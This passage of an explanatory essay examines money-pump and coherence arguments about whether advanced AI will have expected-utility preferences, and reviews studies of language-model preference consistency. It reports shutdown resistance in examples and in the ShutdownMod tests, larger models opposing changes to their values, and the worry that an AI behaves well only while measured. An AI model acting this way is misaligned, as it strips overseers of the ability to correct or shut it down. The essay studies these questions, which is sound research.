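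The policy never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C, which is a problem only if C is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, and the agent would never have given up A for two worse options. Under these conditions, the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness.

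The condition that the agent knows the offers in advance is easier to defend in a philosophical argument than in a forecast about AI. If an agent loses money because it did not know what was coming, its preferences may not be to blame. But a real AI will often not know what offers are coming. A commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If it picks C over A, a trader can charge it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, leaving it with A but two pennies poorer. If it had known about the offers, it would have picked A at the start. Thornley conceded that it may be unreasonable to assume advanced AI will have this knowledge, and that such cases may therefore be a reason to expect transitive preferences.

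### Can a trader or a contract close the gap?

Yudkowsky replied that wherever an agent cannot compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and an agent with no preference would have no reason to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy does object to the one swap that would leave it worse off than before. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of behaviour that fits no utility function but is not dominated, and suggested that Thornley's agents might be like rocks, which avoid losses only because they want nothing.

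Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Elsewhere, he gave an example of an agent that trades the egg for the album, trades it back, and then declines the album plus a dollar. An agent indifferent between the two would have taken the album and the dollar. But a maximizer that liked the egg best could also have made the same choices, so an observer would need to offer them separately and repeatedly to tell the two agents apart.

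Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a more serious reply, a pump that does not depend on luck. The agent holds the egg, and its gap is wide enough that a dollar or two makes no difference to it. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the game:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

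The agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, which it might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album and a dollar less, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent accepts. At the second offer, it then chooses between the egg minus $2 and the album, and it might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2, and again couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it pays a dollar at the start, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

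Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has refused the album will not later take the album minus a dollar, and one that has refused to pay $1 will not later pay $2. Refusing the first offer now leads to the egg or the album at no cost, so the cautious agent refuses. Gustafsson agrees that such a rule would block the pump if rationality required it, but he denies that it does, for much the same reason that he rejects resolute choice. Like his objection to resolute choice, this one does not show that the agent loses money.

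In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences would want to remove those gaps. They describe a committee of two, John and David, that swaps one pizza for another only if both members prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If the committee can't swap mushroom directly for pepperoni, it can get stuck with mushroom even though both members prefer pepperoni.

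Before the offers begin, the two members could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Both gain, and the committee now has complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences are unstable in any system that can make contracts or modify itself. They also listed several weaknesses in the argument, including its assumptions that the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign, and that they agree about which offers are likely to come.

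The committee needs the contract because it refuses every swap across a gap. Thornley's policy allows such swaps, so an agent that knew both offers were coming could go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without changing its preferences. If the offers were uncertain, it could compare complete plans, including randomized ones, and would not pick the plan that the contract improves on. Sami Petersen proved more generally that, in decision trees of any size or complexity, an agent following a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality cannot predictably do better by its own standards with a different sequence of actions. Petersen added that a counterexample would have to show that the agent itself prefers the commitment, not just that its negotiating parts do.

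Another commenter proposed a stricter test, which rejects an option if some alternative is better in one case and better or incomparable in all the others. Thornley replied that this test produces circular preferences. Under it, the album beats a coin flip that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. That coin flip beats the egg. The egg beats a second coin flip, which gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails. The second coin flip beats the album.

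### Continuity

Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death for the second bar. This violates continuity, because no lottery between two bars and death is as good as a single bar. Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. Suppose the person holds a lottery with a tiny chance of death that otherwise gives them two bars. They would give up part of a bar to remove the risk, and would give up just as much if the risk were a million times smaller.

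Gustafsson considers it irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change, although he allows that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps. The person who pays gets a lower risk of death in return, so there is no sure loss. An agent can violate continuity in this way by ranking its goals in strict order, always putting safety before candy. In practice, almost any action slightly changes the risk of death, so such an agent might hardly ever act to get candy.

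### Agents that allow shutdown

Thornley grants that a powerful AI built without much understanding may well turn out close to an expected utility maximizer. But he denies that money pumps would push an agent with initially incomplete preferences to complete them. He wants to build agents whose incomplete preferences keep them from resisting shutdown, and if Wentworth and Lorell were right, a capable agent might remove this safeguard by itself.

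An agent with complete preferences will usually have a preference about when it shuts down. Even if it valued a short run and a long run equally, the slightest improvement to the long one would give it a reason to prevent shutdown. The 2025 version of Thornley's proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. He derives from this and some further conditions that the agent will not accept a loss to make one length more likely than another.

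In one of his examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the number of paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length.

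The argument has exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient, or it might create other agents that resist shutdown. It might also treat its own survival as evidence that it is powerful enough to make far more paperclips, in which case allowing shutdown would no longer be better for every length.

To train such agents, Thornley lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevents the agent from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then learns to vary the length at random. Thornley and colleagues found in 2025 that this works well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

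In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high safety tax, or loss in the agent's performance. He also questions how hard the problem is. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, and an AI might likewise prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop.

Violating continuity could serve the same purpose as a preferential gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of success at those tasks could justify evading it.

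*ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tests whether AI agents comply with shutdown requests. The test can be used however developers trained the agents. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. One reason agents gave for carrying on was that they put the task first.

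## Would advanced AI become coherent, and would that make it dangerous?

Steps 2 and 4 of the argument are forecasts about machines, so no theorem can settle them. Step 2 holds that advanced AI will avoid exposure to sure losses. The case for it starts from how people build AI. Developers work hard to make their systems more competent, abandon those that perform badly, and increasingly use AI to improve the next generation. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this work should tend to remove them.

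### The price of avoiding exploitation

Critics of step 2 answer that an AI gains less from coherent preferences than the pizza example suggests. A money pump usually needs someone to operate it. The cook had to know the diner's preferences, want the penny, and have all three toppings. Chance can also produce the same losing series of offers, but that gives an agent a reason to fix only the inconsistencies it is likely to run into. Someone who wants to exploit an AI could instead lie to it or trade on information it lacks, and both methods work just as well on an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms.

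Making an AI more coherent takes work that could go to something else, such as teaching it to recognize fraud. Coherence also takes a great deal of computation. An agent that tracks only 100 yes-or-no facts about the world faces 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. An agent that merely acts as if it maximized expected utility has the same problem, because something inside it must still produce the right choices. An agent can describe the world more coarsely, at the risk of ignoring details that matter, or settle for an approximation.

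Repairing inconsistent preferences has another disadvantage for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI regards as paying to make things worse. So a repair that takes few enough resources to meet Omohundro's condition can still make things worse by the AI's current preferences.

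Organizations can succeed despite having exploitable preferences. Suppose three board members rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Z, X, Y; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many company boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because such cycles seldom do them much harm.

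All this counts against the claim that AI will be immune to every possible sure loss. It counts less against Yudkowsky's version, which covers only self-defeating behaviour that humans can notice. An AI that deals with people all day has good reason to avoid losses that people could easily inflict on it.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021) defends a claim of this weaker kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent that wastes resources has an incentive to reform itself, its makers have an incentive to fix it, and less wasteful rivals may outcompete it. These pressures are not guaranteed to eliminate the waste. Grace points out that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have sometimes quickly achieved what took evolution that long.

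AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists what must be true before the pressure leads an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to make the problem a priority, be able to alter its own preferences, and respond to the loss by changing them. An agent with circular preferences could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since it approved of every trade.

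The pressure is against waste, so it doesn't affect a resolute agent that uses Buchak's formula, or one that follows Thornley's policy and knows what offers are coming. At most, it makes AI less wasteful, which is not quite the same as making it an expected utility maximizer.

### Tests on language models

Nobody designs language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, around a utility function, so they are a reasonable test of whether coherence appears by itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 of these models pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose which outcome in each pair they preferred. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome.

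More capable models were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The team also compared the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap between them shrank as models became more capable. That is evidence for something like independence, but the average error could be small even if models had the kind of preference for certainty that Allais described.

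The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. But a model with a preferential gap between two options still has to pick one, and the gap can be detected only by slightly improving one of them.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. A model passed on a given alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were:

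| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped models of every size, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since a dip of one answer in 20 counts as a failure. Some failures may also come from preferential gaps, because a model with no preference between two options might answer arbitrarily whichever version it sees.

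Other results from 2026 are more favourable to coherence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence when models choose between real tasks instead of imagined outcomes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks, and found almost perfect transitivity. The models did worse on "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This condition, which differs from the independence axiom, requires that adding a third option not change how strongly a model favours one of the first two over the other. The strength of a model's preference sometimes changed when the list gained an investment that was plainly worse than another on it, or when an option moved to a different place in the list.

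*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some of the remaining cycles come from pooling a model's answers. The model may answer from one consistent ranking on some occasions and from another on others, and combining those answers produces a cycle, much as combining Alice, Bob and Carol's votes did.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the independence axiom directly by asking models to choose between two lotteries, then mixing the same third lottery into both and asking again. Models that reasoned first complied more with the four axioms overall. However, the researchers told the models in this test to maximize their monetary gain, which largely tells them how to rank the lotteries. In the sample question, both options give a 33 per cent chance of $10, and the other 67 per cent of the time one pays $30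 and the other $20. Any agent that likes money chooses the option that can pay $30, including one that uses Buchak's formula, so this question could not detect Allais's pattern.

It is also unclear how much these rankings affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons.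 So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

### Is AI a "hot mess"?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. Their research, done in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, concerns whether a model makes the same mistake every time. They split a model's error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

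error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The measure approaches 1 as more of the error comes from answers that vary between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the share of error from variance fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. The researchers concluded that capable AI is more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

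This measure has little to do with the axioms. The pizza diner who loses a penny in exactly the same way every day violates them with no variance, and a poker player who bluffs at random because that is the best strategy can satisfy them with a lot of variance.

RobertM made a related complaint in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. He argued that the researchers switched from their technical definition of “incoherence” to its everyday meaning, and that most of their experiments showed error-incoherence staying level or falling as models grew. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the error is tiny, and he saw no reason to be reassured about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and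 that he trusts measured trends over thought experiments about superintelligence. RobertM's deeper worry was about an AI that behaves well only while people are measuring it, which the trends cannot rule out.

In another reply, the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error incoherence" in their blog post. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long reasoning. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models.

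### Any behaviour maximizes something

Suppose that AI does become coherent. In 2018 Shah objected that this would tell people nothing about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Take an agent that has an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It looks as foolish as the pizza diner. But its utility might depend on which fruit it has at which time:

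| | After first offer | After second offer | After third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If losing a penny lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, making all three trades gives it 3 − 0.03 = 2.97 units of utility, while keeping the apple throughout gives it 1. The agent is like a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and as Grace remarks, the airline hasn't money-pumped the tourist.

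The same trick works for any behavior. We can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. Under this utility function, even a robot that lies on the floor twitching is a perfect expected utility maximizer. If such utility functions are allowed, step 3 is true of every machine, dangerous or not, and step 4 fails.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that coherence is very hard to define for real-world behaviour. If preferences can be about whole histories of the world, no behaviour counts as incoherent. Restricting them to the state of the world at a single moment excludes ordinary preferences, such as wanting to keep a promise, that depend on what happened earlier. The axioms of expected utility theory also concern what an agent would choose in many hypothetical situations, but an observer sees only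 the choices it actually makes.

Grace replies that an agent can look coherent without being coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences it actually has. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

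This is a good answer to Shah, but it requires preferences to be something inside the agent that causes its choices, whereas under Arbital's definition they are only dispositions to choose. It is hard to say what a language model's inner preferences are. In one transcript published by Tak and colleagues, a small model choosing between $20 and $30 writes in its reasoning that the right answer is "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, then answers that it prefers the $30.

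Gustafsson blocks the redescription differently. He counts two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. An apple now and an apple later are then the same outcome unless it could be rational to care about the timing, so the fruit trader is still irrational. This preserves the money pump as a criticism of the agent, but it is less useful for forecasting what a machine will do, because a machine might care about things that no rational agent would.

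The view that capable AI will care mainly about states of the world is more useful for forecasting. Companies train AI to produce results, such as working software or satisfied customers, rather than to perform a particular sequence of actions. Grace expects AI systems that have anything like preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and to become more consistent versions of themselves. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated. Once it is more consistent, it will also waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. This is plausible, but it depends on what AI systems care about to begin with, which the axioms don't specify.

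### From coherence to danger

A utility function over states of the world can still be harmless. Omohundro's chess robot is worrying because every further game adds to its utility, wherever and whenever it plays, so it can always use more time and matter. A robot whose goal is to win one game this afternoon has much less use for either, and little reason to resist being switched off this evening. An agent has the most reason to gain resources and resist shutdown when its utility function covers long periods and large areas and can always be increased further.

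Perhaps most possible goals are like this. Suppose an AI can allow shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If its utilities for the four outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, there is a 75 per cent chance that it can get its favourite only by staying on. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined this kind of reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* and found that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, or give them more options later. He found no such general bias toward self-preservation or acquiring resources, so agents would be biased toward these only when they brought one of the other advantages. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

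Real AI systems don't get their goals at random, and training could make them safer or more dangerous than Gallow's agents. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as Omohundro would predict, but also more averse to gaining power by coercion. Their study also shows that consistent preferences can be bad, since the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

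Incoherence would not make AI safe either. An agent that ranks its plans by Buchak's formula violates independence, but if it wants paperclips, it still prefers a plan that produces more of them in every case. It might be especially keen to disable its off switch, because a cautious agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and shutdown could bring them about. One commenter on RobertM's post argued that an AI could be less coherent than its opponents and still overpower them if it were sufficiently more intelligent. Such an AI might not fix its inconsistencies because it had better uses for the effort. An AI can also do great harm without a hostile goal. Hägele and colleagues imagine one that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.
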